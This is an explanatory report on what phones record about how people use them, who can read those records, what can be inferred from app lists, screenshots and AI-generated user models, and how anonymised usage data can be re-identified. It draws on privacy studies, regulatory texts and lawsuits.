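# Privacy risks of tracking how people use their phones, and how far consent, on-device processing and anonymisation reduce them

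## What do phones record about how people use them, and who can read it?

Interaction data is a record of which apps someone opens on their phone and when, what they tap, swipe and type, and what the screen shows while they do it. People create most of it without deciding to, and few ever look at it. Android uses it to work out which apps may run in the background. App makers use it to find out where customers get stuck, and AI assistants now read the screen to answer questions about it or carry out tasks.

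Companies that collect records of phone use tend to reassure people that names have been removed, that the user agreed, or that the data never leaves the phone. Each can be true and still leave a good deal exposed, depending on the record. The most important records come from five sources: the operating system's log of app use, code that measures use inside individual apps, accessibility services, screen recording, and AI assistants that read the screen.

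### The operating system's log

Android logs which app is in the foreground and when. Any app can read its own entries, but it needs a special permission to read those of other apps. According to Android Developers' *UsageStatsManager*, Google's reference page for programmers, the app must declare that permission and the user must grant it in Settings. The phone keeps individual events for a few days, and after that only totals by day, week, month and year.

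The app-usage log records which apps were on screen and when, but not what they displayed. It would include a banking app being open from 7:42 to 7:45, for example, but not the account balance. It is the least detailed of the five records, though an app's name alone can be revealing. The log stays on the phone until an app with permission reads it. After that, where the data goes depends on that app's maker.

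Google's Pixel phones keep another record, which they use to suggest apps. According to Google's *Get personalized actions, app suggestions, and more with Device Personalization Services*, it includes the apps a person has opened, how long they used certain ones, the time and date, whether headphones were connected, and approximate location. The phone encrypts all of this before storing it, and keeps the location for two weeks and the rest for five weeks. It backs up this record to the user's Google Account, but not the information it uses for other personal suggestions. Some history of app use therefore leaves the phone in encrypted form and moves to the owner's next phone.

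### Code inside apps

App makers seldom build their own measuring tools. Instead, they add a software development kit, or SDK, which *The SDK in Your App May Be Your Next Class Action Lawsuit*, a briefing by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes as a package of pre-built code that a developer drops into an app. The phone therefore runs code from several companies inside what the user sees as one app. The simplest measuring code, analytics, sends a short message to a server each time something happens, such as a screen opening or a customer pressing a button.

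Those messages can be very personal. In 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested six period-tracking apps, including Stardust. Stardust began sending data to outside tracking services as soon as it opened, before the tester had entered anything, and the testers found no clear setting that stopped this completely, according to PPC Land's *Mozilla rates Stardust 2 of 10 over symptom data*. SC Media's *Period tracking app Stardust shares sensitive user data with third parties* (2026) reports that the app sent birthdates, reproductive goals and specific symptoms to RudderStack, an analytics company whose contract forbids it to sell or use them. Mozilla's *Privacy Review* adds that by May 2026 Stardust's privacy policy named Meta's and Google's ad-measurement tools as partners with which it shares activity data. Stardust was the only app in the test that Mozilla found passing health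 details to outside companies.

Stardust sent the data under a unique code instead of a name. Data like this is pseudonymised, meaning that the name is removed but a code still links all the data about one person. Data is anonymised only when nobody can tie it to a person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. According to SC Media, the US Federal Trade Commission has warned that data like Stardust's is not truly anonymous.

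Session replay tools record more than analytics tools do. The French data protection authority's *Draft recommendation concerning session replay tools* (CNIL, 2026), published for consultation, defines them as tools that capture a user's whole journey through a site or app, including taps, scrolling and typed input. An employee can then watch a replay of the visit. Amplitude, an analytics firm whose own replay product competes with both methods, described two ways of making these recordings in March 2025. Some tools take a screenshot every second and stitch the pictures together. Others convert each piece of the screen (a line of text, an image, a checkbox) into its web-page equivalent and redraw it later. Both methods capture the text on the screen unless someone has set the tool to mask it.

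A replay tool records only the app that contains it, so it needs none of the permissions that protect other apps' screens, and the phone shows the user no permission request. NDTV's *Popular iPhone Apps Said to Be Secretly Recording Your Screen* reported that none of the apps in the best-known case had needed their users' permission.

In August 2018 Air Canada leaked the personal data, including passport numbers, of up to 20,000 users of its mobile app. A specialist who writes as The App Analyst then intercepted the app's traffic and found a replay tool from a company called Glassbox, which captured images of the screen. Naked Security's *iPhone apps record your screen sessions without asking* (2019) reports that Glassbox covers sensitive fields with black boxes, but the customer has to configure where they go, and Air Canada had done this badly. The boxes covered the password field when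 someone logged in, but not when they created an account or reset a forgotten password. Using the app's "show password" option, The App Analyst could read the password in the captured image. Card numbers were also readable. Anyone at Air Canada with access to the screenshot database could have read both.

The evidence does not show that the replays caused the August breach, which involved no passwords or card numbers. But the case shows that masking depends on the app's maker thinking of every screen where a secret can appear. The news site TechCrunch then had The App Analyst test other apps that used Glassbox. He found some unmasked email addresses and postal codes, but nothing as bad as in Air Canada's app. Some apps sent the replays to Glassbox and others to their own servers. TechCrunch found no mention of the practice in the privacy policies of Air Canada, Expedia, Hotels.com and Singapore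 Airlines. Apple responded by telling developers to obtain consent and show a visible sign when recording, or be removed from the App Store.

Session replay continued after 2019, and the CNIL describes its use as growing. The CNIL's draft text says that publishers need consent before they record, because their services would work perfectly well without replay. The CNIL has since issued the final text, *Outils de rejeu de session*. In the United States, the argument mostly takes place in lawsuits. Top Class Actions' *CVS class action alleges retailer allows third parties to access mobile app* summarises one, which alleges that replay software in a pharmacy chain's app captured names, addresses and prescription details. *Have you used the Opal screen time app?* (Richards, 2026) reports another lawsuit's claim that Opal, an app for cutting down on phone use, sent users' answers to its opening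 questions, along with data about their devices, to Amplitude. Both claims are allegations so far.

### Accessibility services and screen recording

Accessibility services are an Android feature for disabled users. A screen reader, for example, needs to read what other apps display to speak it aloud, so Android lets accessibility services read other apps' screens and press their buttons. Once the user turns a service on in Settings, it works across the phone.

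*A Need-finding Study for Understanding Text Entry in Smartphone App Usage* (2021) used an app called CrossAppTracker, which ran as an accessibility service on participants' phones. It logged taps, keystrokes, clipboard events and changes of focus in all native apps, and recorded when the screen went on or off. It could not follow what people did inside web applications, but a Yahoo study cited in the paper found that people spent only 10% of their smartphone time in the browser and 90% in apps. Participants could exclude sensitive apps, such as banking and medical ones, from the keystroke log, and the researchers kept the rest in protected storage under a protocol approved by an ethics board. The researchers took these precautions themselves, and a less careful developer with the same access could log the same events and upload them anywhere.

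Screen recording is cruder because it captures everything visible, as video or a series of stills. An app can record the whole display, including other apps, only after the user accepts a system prompt, and the phone shows a sign while the recording runs. The app's maker decides where the files go.

Most people record their screens for a minute or two, and the clearest figures on all-day recording come from a desktop computer. *Activity Frames* (Iyamu, 2026) describes software that stored a snapshot at each click, app switch or visible change, and another after about 30 seconds without input. On Iyamu's own machine, this produced 128,756 snapshots over 51 active days, or roughly 2,500 a day, all held locally. An AI agent that read a condensed version of one day answered questions about it with 98.4% accuracy, so the volume of data offers little protection. These figures come from one person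 at a desk, and phone use comes in shorter bursts, but they give a rough sense of scale.

### What an assistant sees

Screen context is whatever is on the display when an assistant reads it, as an image or as text. The privacy risk depends largely on who decides when the assistant reads the display.

Sometimes the user decides when an assistant reads the screen. Beebom's *Google Gemini Intelligence on Android launched* gives the example of a person holding down the power button while viewing a grocery list and asking Google's current assistant for a shopping cart with those items in it. The assistant reads that one screen, and the user can see what is on it and close anything private first.

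Proactive assistance, meaning suggestions that nobody asked for, cannot work like this. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, which explains an EU decision on Android, gives the example of a flight number that appears on the screen when the user's partner asks about it in a message. To show the number, software must already have been reading the conversation and have had access to the booking email. It has to observe a great many moments to find the few that call for a suggestion. The Commission calls the data collected this way ambient data, a continuous stream from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers.

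A phone agent, which taps and types in apps to carry out a task, reads one screen after another but can stop when the task ends. The Commission describes it as working in a separate virtual window, so the owner can do something else while it works. The owner may therefore not be looking at the screens that the agent reads.

The main products of late 2026 mix these modes. Apple (2026) announced Siri AI on June 8, with a beta due later in the year that will at first exclude iPhones in the EU. Its "onscreen awareness" lets a user who gets a text about a potluck ask what to bring. Siri also draws on messages, emails and photos, and on third-party apps whose developers have connected them to Spotlight, the phone's search index. Nearly all of Apple's examples start with a request. The exception is automatic proofreading, which works in most third-party apps too and requires software to read text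 as people type it. Apple runs the index on the phone. It runs the AI models partly on the phone and partly on its own servers, where it says it stores nothing.

Google announced on May 12 that Gemini Intelligence would come to its most advanced phones first (Brooks, 2026, *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*). According to Google's *Android’s Agentic Future*, its app automation starts only when the user gives an order, reaches only the apps the user has allowed, and shows a notification that can't be dismissed while it runs. Magic Cue, the proactive part, runs in the background, and Google says it protects the data with isolated areas on the phone and in the cloud. Google's account gives no figure for how often Magic Cue looks at the screen or how much it keeps. The feature is not available in Germany, according to heise online's *Google introduces Gemini Intelligence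 for Android*.

Assistants from other companies have access to much less, for now. Android users can make ChatGPT their default assistant, but in that role it only responds in speech and text. In *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini’s job on Android*, Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026) found unreleased code that instructs ChatGPT to read the screen again for every question about it, including follow-ups. The code also contains permission text covering contacts, recent calls and text messages. OpenAI may never release these features. However, the EU decision requires Google to give rival assistants access to its screen-reading features by August 2027, if the user consents.

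### One minute of use

In an invented but ordinary minute, a woman opens her clinic's app, looks at an appointment and copies the check-in code. She then switches to a messaging app and replies to her sister, who has asked whether she is free on Thursday. This example assumes that all of the routes are active, although on most phones only some would be.

| Route | She opens the clinic's app | She copies the code | She replies to her sister |
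|---|---|---|---|
| Android's usage log | The app's name and the time | Nothing | The messaging app's name and the time |
| Analytics code in the clinic's app | A message that the appointment screen opened, under an identifier | A message about the tap, if the clinic set one up | Nothing |
| Session replay in the clinic's app | Each screen and each tap | The code itself, unless masked | Nothing |
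| Accessibility service | The taps and the text on the screen | A clipboard event, and the code as screen text | The sister's question and every keystroke of the answer |
| Whole-screen recording | Everything visible, unless the app blocks capture | The code, with the same exception | Both sides of the conversation |
| Assistant, on request | Nothing unless she asks | Nothing unless she asks | The visible messages, if she wants help with the answer |
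| Proactive assistant | Whatever the product observes in the background | Possibly the code | The conversation, before she has asked for anything |

Even the usage log, which looks harmless by comparison, holds the clinic's name and the time of the visit to its app. Of the records the clinic is involved in, the session replay holds the most about the appointment, but it holds nothing about the sister. The broadest routes also pick up the sister's words, although she has agreed to nothing and may not know which software runs on the other phone. The copied code is protected on only one route. Google says the suggestion service on Pixel phones neither saves nor uploads what a person copies and pastes, but that promise doesn't cover a replay tool in the clinic's app.

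### Who can read the record

The same company often makes both the assistant and the phone, and its software runs beneath everything else on the phone. Apple and Google describe limits on what they can see, and much of the privacy argument is about whether outsiders can check those limits. Phone makers also run ordinary apps of their own. Adorno (2026), in *Apple Has Been Recording Your Every Move On The App Store*, reported in June that Apple may be recording how people interact with its store.

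**App makers and their suppliers** can read the data their own code collects. In the clinic's case, the readers could be the clinic's staff, the firm that built the app and the replay vendor. The CNIL's draft also covers vendors that reuse the recordings, with the app maker's agreement, for their own purposes, such as improving the product.

**Advertisers and data buyers** also get interaction data through SDKs. In August 2025 a California jury found Meta liable over Flo, another period tracker. According to IAPP's *Dressing old laws in class action suits*, the plaintiffs claimed that code from Meta and Google inside the app had intercepted users' interactions, including cycle timing and details of their sex lives, for advertising among other uses. In April 2026 a federal judge let a similar case proceed against InMobi, a large mobile ad network, Frankfurt Kurnit reports. The ruling doesn't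 decide whether the claims are true, but the case concerns ordinary ad-serving code of a kind found in many apps.

**Thieves** can steal usage records from the servers that store them, or they can steal the phone. A server holds many people's records, while a phone holds only one person's. But if the phone is unlocked, the thief can also read its messages and email and use its assistant to search them.

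**Household members** get less attention than they should. A partner or parent may know the passcode and need no technical skill, and encryption does not protect against someone who can unlock the phone that way. New features can show such a person more. Apple's Siri app syncs past conversations across a user's devices, so a question asked on a phone could turn up on an iPad that the family shares. Google plans a dashboard that shows which assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. It is meant to help users check on the assistant, but anyone else holding the phone could read it too.

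**Police and courts** can demand records from whoever holds them. SC Media lists law enforcement demands among the risks in the Stardust case, whether or not there is a contract. Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told the BBC that merely using a reproductive health app can reveal to the police that there is health data to obtain (EPIC, *BBC: How period trackers share your private details*, 2026). For the woman in the example, the single line in the usage log would be enough to point an investigator to the clinic. The investigator could then demand records from the clinic, its replay vendor or the maker of her assistant, depending on who had kept a copy, and she might not hear about it until much later.

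## What can be worked out about a person from app use and screen contents?

Companies that hold interaction data often want to know things that customers never typed in, such as whether they are married or thinking of changing jobs. To infer them, a company can recruit people who will answer a questionnaire and let it record their phone use. Software then looks for patterns that go with each answer. It might find, for example, that people with a certain app tend to be single, or that people who make calls late at night tend to be outgoing. The company applies those patterns to everyone else, including people who would have refused to answer.

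A company can use answers from a small group of people to make guesses about a far larger one. Researchers have found usable patterns with fewer than 4,000 participants. TalkingData, a Chinese data company, was collecting and selling records of app use from more than 750 million phone users, according to Sekara, Alessandretti and colleagues (2021) in *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage*.

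### Basic facts from a list of apps

*You Are What Apps You Use* (Malmi and Weber, 2016) tested how much a list of the apps someone uses reveals about them, ignoring how often and for how long they used each one. The data came from 3,760 Android users in the United States whom Verto Analytics, a market research firm, had paid to run an app that logged which other apps they opened. The study covered one month in 2015, in which the average person used 83 apps.

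For each trait, Malmi and Weber divided people into two equally large groups, so that random guessing would be right half the time. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula that gives each app a positive or negative weight and adds up the weights of the apps a person uses. They tested the formula only on people whose data they had not used to set the weights.

| Trait | The two groups | Correct guesses |
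|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men, women | 82.3% |
| Age | 18 to 32, 33 and over | 77.1% |
| Race | White, non-white | 72.7% |
| Marital status | Married, single | 72.5% |
| Children | None, at least one | 63.5% |
| Household income | Up to $40,000, above $40,000 | 60.3% |

Income was the hardest to guess, at only ten percentage points better than a coin toss. These are averages, and accuracy varied widely between people. For half of the users, the formula could predict gender with 97% accuracy, because some apps strongly indicate a particular trait. In the sample, 97% of the people who used Period Tracker were women, and 98% of OkCupid's users were single. Most apps are weaker evidence. About 78% of Snapchat's users were under 33, so guessing that every Snapchat user was under 33 would have been wrong for more than one in five.

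Malmi and Weber also replaced the names of the apps with their categories in Google's store, keeping only the number of apps each person used in each of 48 categories. Accuracy in predicting gender fell from 82% to 75%, so most of the information about gender remained, and making app data slightly less detailed is unlikely to make it harmless. Training the software on 2,300 people instead of 100 raised accuracy for gender by more than ten points, and a large company could train on many more.

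App lists are roughly as revealing as better-known kinds of data. *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviors* (2017) compares studies by how often software, given data about one man and one woman, can tell which is which. It could do so 90% of the time from app use, 93% from Facebook Likes and 85% from web browsing history.

Seneviratne and Seneviratne (2015) looked at religion, which Malmi and Weber did not, and used a different method that required no patterns from other users. They trained software to decide from an app's store description whether the app had to do with a particular religion. Then they looked at a single snapshot of the apps on each participant's phone. Seventy-nine participants had said that they were Christian, Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist.

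When the software found at least one religious app on a phone, its prediction of the owner's religion was right 90% of the time. But it identified only 24% of believers, because the others had no such app. When it required two religious apps, every prediction was right, but it identified only 5% of believers, about four people. So an app list can reveal religion quite reliably, but only for a minority of believers.

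To find out which companies could make guesses like these, Seneviratne and Seneviratne also examined the tracking code in their participants' apps in 2015. They found two common trackers that read the list of installed apps. One belonged to InMobi, the ad network now facing a privacy lawsuit in the United States, and its code was on 79% of participants' phones. The code may work differently now.

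### Personality from a month of phone use

Personality is harder to determine than age, and harder to check. For *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, Stachl, Au and colleagues (2020) recorded how 624 volunteers used their phones for 30 days, using an app that a Munich university had built. The app logged calls, app launches, music, photos, location, and when the screen went on and off. It also logged the length of text messages but not their contents, and scrambled contacts' names and numbers.

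The volunteers also took a 300-question test of the "Big Five", the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. The researchers reduced 25 million logged events to 1,821 measures, such as the average number of calls at night, and trained software to estimate each person's test scores from them. The baseline for comparison was a program that gave everyone the average score.

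The results are correlations between the estimated personality scores and the real ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The correlation was 0.37 for extraversion, 0.31 for conscientiousness and 0.29 for openness. For agreeableness it was 0.05, no better than the baseline. The software could not estimate emotional stability overall, only two of the narrower traits that make it up. The highest correlation was 0.40, for sociableness, which is one component of extraversion.

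With a correlation of 0.40, software would correctly pick the more sociable of two random people about 63% of the time, if scores follow the usual bell curve. That would be a poor basis for deciding whom to hire, but it would still be useful to an advertiser who wants to show one advert to a million outgoing people and a different one to a million shy people.

Some of the clues were habits that people would be unlikely to think of hiding. People who unplugged their phones with more than 60% charge scored higher, on average, for love of order. People who made and received more calls at night were more sociable. Stachl and colleagues stress that such effects may not hold outside their sample, which was young (24 on average) and well educated, but they expect that software could predict traits more accurately if it also had the contents of messages or of the screen. They argue that people should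 know whether they are agreeing to have their app use measured or their private traits predicted, since one permission currently tends to cover both.

### Software that reads the screen

Vision-language models, which are AI models that take in images as well as text, have made screen contents usable for working out things about a person. They also remove the need for a questionnaire. Malmi and Weber had to choose six traits in advance and find people whose answers they knew. A general-purpose AI model has learned enough about the world from its training to describe whatever a screen seems to reveal about the person using it.

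*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes software that infers things about a person from what they do on a computer. It writes plain statements about the user, each with a confidence score, and revises them as it gets more evidence. From a wedding invitation, for example, it could conclude that the user had a friend's wedding to attend and, less confidently, that they needed to buy or rent a suit.

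The researchers first tested the software on email. Eighteen people each gave it 200 messages and marked a sample of the statements it produced as true or false. They judged 76% to be true, including all of those in which the software had the highest confidence. Five people then ran the software on their own computers for five days while it took screenshots, and judged 79% of the statements they checked to be true.

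Because the statements could be about anything, their accuracy can't usefully be compared with chance. Some were true but trivial, such as the name of a participant's employer. The most useful comparison is with a simpler version of the system that looked at each email on its own, with no memory of earlier ones. It scored 74%, which is not statistically different from the full system's score. The full system's extra components mostly improved its estimates of its own uncertainty. Anyone with access to someone's messages and an ordinary AI model could therefore produce statements that are about as accurate, with very little engineering.

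Some of the software's statements were far from trivial. It wrote that one participant was unhappy with their job and that another might be feeling stressed by unread emails, and both participants marked these as correct. For a third, who was moving house, it worked out who the roommate was, what their budget was, and that the participant was worried about the move, although half of the conversation with the roommate was not in English. The study shows what the software can pick up in less than a week, but with only five participants, all acquaintances of the researchers or acquaintances of acquaintances, it can't show how often the software would be right about the general public.

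*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author, is the closest equivalent for phones. It used four weeks of screenshots from the phones of 20 adults, recorded in 2021, with 1.9 million images covering 1,837 hours. Google's Gemini model turned the images into about 360,000 short descriptions of what the person was doing, roughly one for every 15 seconds of use. The descriptions covered games, shopping, banking and private messages. Together they formed a written diary of each owner's month, and the owners did not have to label anything.

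The researchers then tried to predict what each person would do next. They trained a small model on each person's first two weeks of data, gave it 16 consecutive actions from the fourth week, and had it predict the next eight. Another AI model scored each prediction from 0 (nothing in common with what happened) to 1 (a match). The trained models averaged 0.38. The best alternative, the commercial model Gemini 3.0 Flash, averaged 0.27 when it could look up similar moments from the person's past. About 17% of the trained models' predictions were broadly right, scoring 0.5 or more. Among the 10% of predictions in which the models were most confident, 26% were broadly right.

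These numbers are modest, though getting eight actions in a row broadly right is hard. The notes the models wrote while making their predictions may be a bigger privacy problem than the predictions. They described one person who spent the day looking at houses on a map and the evening moving between social media apps, and another who used the phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys. A company or a partner could learn a lot from such notes even if every prediction were wrong. The researchers did not check how accurate the notes were.

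Guessing what someone wants before they touch the phone is harder still. In *FingerTip 20K* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 95 people in China wrote down what they were about to do on their phones, day after day for a month. AI models then guessed each intention from the person's profile, the time, the kind of place they were in, and up to 20 of their recent intentions. The best general-purpose model was right 12.8% of the time. Human volunteers got 30.3% right on the same task, so much of the difficulty lies in the task itself, because the record often doesn't show what a person will want next. A small model trained on the researchers' data reached 26.0%. All the models did better when they could see the first few screenshots of what the person was doing.

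Most of the AI models in these tests are now a generation or more behind the best on sale, so their scores are better read as a minimum for what is possible. Training a model for the task also makes a large difference. *GUITrans2Act* (2026) reports that two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Qwen3.5-9B, invented many steps when they had to work out from a series of phone screenshots what the user had done. The paper's own model, trained specifically for this, followed the real steps closely. Until such models are common, a diary that an ordinary AI model writes from someone's screen may contain things the person never did.

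### Why a screen reveals more than a usage log

A screenshot can show a company directly what it would have to guess from a usage log. In the earlier example, the log showed only that a woman had opened her clinic's app, and when. A company might suspect that she was ill, but she could have been paying a bill or booking a check-up for her son. A screenshot could show the name of the department and the reason for the appointment, just as it could show a bank balance or a message about a divorce. Because the company doesn't need to infer these details, the accuracy figures for app lists are of little use in judging the risk from screenshots.

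The software also draws inferences from messages other people send, like the sister's in the same example. In the email test by Shaikh and colleagues, one participant was surprised to find statements that named friends who had not joined the study, even though the software had a filter meant to keep out anything the user would not expect it to record. Across the test, participants objected to 7 of 180 statements on privacy grounds.

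Other people's words on the screen also cause mistakes. One participant had received a phishing email, and the software inferred with fairly high confidence that its subject was one of the participant's own interests. A usage log is less prone to this error because an app normally appears there only if the owner opens it, whereas anyone can put words on someone else's screen by sending a message.

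Finally, a company can go back to stored screenshots with new questions. Most of what an app list from 2015 could reveal was clear at the time, but screenshots from 2021 became far more revealing once AI models could read them. When the 20 phone users in the 2026 study had their screens recorded, nobody had the tools to turn their month into a diary this cheaply. Someone who agrees to screen recording today can't know what software will be able to get out of it in five years.

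The experiments probably understate how much an ordinary screen reveals about a person. Yang and colleagues asked participants not to upload anything private, let them choose which moments to record, and then removed whatever still looked sensitive. A proactive assistant running in the background captures the screen without anyone choosing the moments. Yang and colleagues warn that continuous screen capture, combined with a profile of the user, would let an attacker or a careless company reconstruct a person's contacts, locations and sensitive behaviour.

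### Clues from outside the phone

Some inferences don't require any of these records. Tapping on a phone makes it move slightly, changes how much power it draws, and alters the faint radio signals that its screen gives off. Researchers have used all three to work out what people type. Cheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Capacitive Touchscreens at Risk*, recovered PINs, typed text and the kind of app in use with a sensor placed a few centimetres from the phone. Wi-Fi encryption hides what a phone sends, but not the size and timing of the traffic. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone User Fingerprinting on Wireless Traffic*, used these to identify which app someone was using and which of 12 participants it was. Anonymisation, consent and on-device processing do little to prevent leaks like these. But the attacker has to be nearby and interested in a particular person or place,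 and the tests involved few people and devices, so for most people software on the phone is the bigger worry.

### What a weak predictor does with a rare trait

If software predicts a trait with 82% accuracy and half of the people have that trait, as in Malmi and Weber's evenly divided groups, then someone it labels as having the trait has an 82% chance of having it. When the trait is rare, the chance is much lower.

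Suppose an insurer wants to find people with a medical condition that affects one person in a hundred. It runs software on the app lists of 100,000 people, and the software is right 82% of the time, both for people who have the condition and for people who don't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |
| Don't have it | 17,820 | 81,180 | 99,000 |
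| Total | 18,640 | 81,360 | 100,000 |

The software flags 18,640 people, of whom 820 have the condition. That is 4.4%, or about one in 23. The rest are false positives, because healthy people far outnumber those with the condition. A program that told everyone they were healthy would be right 99% of the time but would miss everyone who has the condition.

Members of the flagged group are still more than four times as likely as the average person to have the condition. That would make the list valuable to an advertiser selling a treatment, since showing an advert to the wrong person costs almost nothing. But if the insurer raised its prices for everyone on the list, it would overcharge 17,820 people who don't have the condition, while 180 people who do have it would pay the normal price. How much harm a wrong guess does depends mostly on what it is used for.

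More accurate software would make fewer wrong guesses about who has a condition, but it could still make many. Among 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom have the condition, software that was right 99% of the time for both those with it and those without it would flag 990 people who have it and 990 who don't, so half of the people flagged would not have the condition. They usually can't see the guess or correct it.

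This arithmetic mainly protects people against guesses that software pieces together from many weak clues, such as a shopping app and a weather app. It offers much less protection to someone who has an app made for people with the condition, just as the believers with a religious app were easy to spot. It offers none to someone whose test result was on the screen when the software took a screenshot, because the insurer could read the result.

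## Can someone be identified from interaction data once the name is removed?

A company that pseudonymises its customers' data replaces their names with codes, but it still has one record per person, showing which apps that person used and perhaps when. Someone who already knows a few of these facts about a customer can look for the matching record and read the rest of it.

Researchers call what the attacker already knows auxiliary information. It can be ordinary, such as four apps that a colleague has noticed on someone's phone. *On the Unicity of Smartphone Applications* (Achara, Acs and Castelluccia, 2015) describes a commercial version. Twitter had begun to collect lists of the apps on its users' phones. Suppose it removed its users' names and passed the lists to an advertising company. That company's code runs inside many apps, so it might already know that a certain phone has four of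 them. If only one list contains all four, the company has found the list for that phone and can see every other app on it. Replacing the apps' names with scrambled codes would not help, because the company could scramble the names of its four apps in the same way and search for the results.

Unicity measures how often such a search would succeed. For each person in a dataset, researchers pick a few facts from that person's record and count how many records contain all of them. Unicity is the share of people for whom the count is one. If unicity is 30% for four apps, knowing four of a person's apps would lead an attacker to a single record for 30 people in every 100.

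### How many apps does it take?

Achara and colleagues studied 54,893 Android users of Carat, a research app that looks for what drains the battery. For seven months in 2013, Carat recorded which apps were running whenever the battery level changed. Over time, this produced something close to a full list of the apps on each phone, 42 on average, not counting built-in ones. Almost 99% of users had a list that nobody else in the data had. An attacker who knew any four of a person's apps could single them out about 95% of the time.

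Sekara and colleagues ran a similar test on a year of records from 3.5 million people in 33 countries. An attacker who knew four random apps from each person's list could single out 21.8% of people. Knowing the four least popular apps on each list raised that to 91.2%.

A few apps have millions of users but most have hardly any, so knowing that someone has a rare app narrows down who they could be far more than knowing they have a popular one. Having a particular clinic's app, as the woman in the earlier example did, rules out nearly everybody else. Attackers can easily find out which apps are rare, for instance by collecting popularity figures from Google Play.

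Sekara and colleagues call both scenarios unrealistic. They think an attacker would usually know more about someone than a few random apps, and they treat 91.2% as an upper limit. A real attacker probably falls somewhere between the two. A coworker who glances at someone's phone will mostly see popular apps, whereas the maker of an obscure app knows that each of its users has an app few other people have.

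Sekara and colleagues' figure of 21.8% is far below the 95% from the Carat data partly because their crowd was 65 times larger, which makes it harder to single people out. The two teams also counted differently. Achara and colleagues took every combination of four apps that appeared in the Carat data and calculated the share that belonged to only one person. They chose this measure because an attacker might know any combination, however obscure, but it gives enormous weight to people with long lists. The longest list had 541 apps, which makes about 3.5 billion sets of four, while a list of 42 apps makes about 112,000, so one person counted for as much as 30,000 average users. When Achara and colleagues instead picked a person at random and then picked apps from that person's list, unicity fell by as much as 50 percentage points for small numbers of apps. Sekara and colleagues also started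 from the person, so their figure is the better guide to how likely four random apps are to single out an ordinary user.

Tu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Your Apps Give You Away*, also started from the person and got a much higher figure. They used one week of network traffic from 1.37 million customers of a mobile operator in Shanghai to work out which of 2,000 popular apps each customer had used. Among people with more than ten apps, four random apps singled out 88%. Leaving out people with short lists probably raised the figure. The data also contained few users for each app. The 50th most popular app had about 6,600, less than 0.5% of the customers, so even a fairly popular app would narrow the search a good deal. Times and places narrowed it further, and three random entries from the traffic, each giving an app, a time and a location, singled out 80% of users.

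How easily people can be singled out also varies by country and season. Sekara and colleagues drew groups of 20,000 people from each country and assumed that the attacker knew five random apps each person had used in one month. This was enough to single out 41% of people in Finland and 67% in the United States. People were also easier to single out between June and August, when they used more travel, weather and sports apps. A company therefore can't assume that a test of its data in one country or season will hold in another.

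### From a record to a name

Sekara and colleagues found that a set of apps can single out one person's record in a dataset, but they note that this does not reveal who the person is. Linking the record to a name requires information from another source.

Sometimes the attacker starts with a name and looks for that person's records. Tournier and de Montjoye (2022), in *Expanding the attack surface*, recall the best-known case, in which a researcher found the health records of William Weld, the Governor of Massachusetts, in data without names by matching his date of birth, gender and postal code, which were all public. They also mention a US priest who was identified and outed with the help of Wi-Fi connection data.

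Phone traffic can also contain details that identify the user. The operator in Shanghai found that some of its customers' traffic included their account numbers on Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network. It used these to look up the profiles of more than 32,000 customers, so that Tu and colleagues could compare men with women and active users with less active ones. The operator replaced the account numbers with random codes before handing over the data, but anyone with the original traffic could have done the same lookup without matching any apps.

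An attacker can learn something about a person without finding their exact record. Achara and colleagues point out that if several records fit the known facts and all of them include another app, the attacker knows that the person has that app too. For example, if a coworker has seen four apps on someone's phone, and the three records with those apps all include a clinic's app, the coworker learns that the person has the clinic's app.

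Advertisers often want to recognise the same customer again, which doesn't require a name. Android gives each phone an advertising code for this purpose. Users can reset the code, but Sekara and colleagues note that nobody can reset their habits. A company that stores lists of users' apps could match the list under a new code to one under an old code and continue the same profile.

### Touch gestures

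People also differ in how they touch the screen. Masood, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Touch and You're Trapp(ck)ed*, built an Android app with four small games that required swiping, tapping, typing and writing with a finger. It recorded where each finger landed, how hard it pressed, how much of the screen it covered and how long the movement took. Eighty-nine people produced 40,600 gestures. Swipes, typing and handwriting together carried up to 98.5% of the information needed to tell the participants apart. The software correctly identified returning participants 90% of the time from several swipes and 91% of the time from several handwriting samples.

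Researchers measure identifying information in bits. Each bit halves the number of people the data could have come from, so 10 bits narrow a crowd down to about one person in a thousand, and 20 bits to about one in a million. Telling 89 people apart takes only about 6.5 bits, so the study could not have found more than that, however distinctive people's gestures are. It doesn't show whether gestures carry the 20 bits needed to find one person among a million.

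Some of the differences may also have come from the phones, since the participants used 49 different models, whose screens may not measure pressure in the same way. Masood and colleagues left it to future work to test whether software could recognise someone who moves from one device to another.

*Touchalytics* (2012) tested touch patterns as a way to check who is holding a phone. It reports that an Android app, as with session replay, needs no special permission to record gestures but can read only the touches made inside it. This limit protects people less when one company's code is in many apps, because that company could compare the gestures from each.

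Unlike a list of apps, the way someone touches a screen is a trait of the person rather than the phone. If a couple shares a tablet, its list of apps describes both of them, but their swipes could show which of them is using it. A company that wants to build separate profiles of people in a household could find that more useful than a name.

### Matching records from different months

In the app studies, what the attacker knew came from the same months as the dataset. In practice, an attacker might know what someone did this spring and have a dataset from last autumn. In *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, Oliveira, Yang and colleagues (2025) call people identifiable if their data differ from everyone else's at one time, and re-identifiable if the same pattern still picks them out later. Among 2,148 people in Germany, the combination of a person's four most visited websites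 was unique in 95% of cases. To test re-identifiability, the researchers compared each person's ten most visited sites across two consecutive five-hour stretches and could match 80% of people, but they make no claim about longer gaps.

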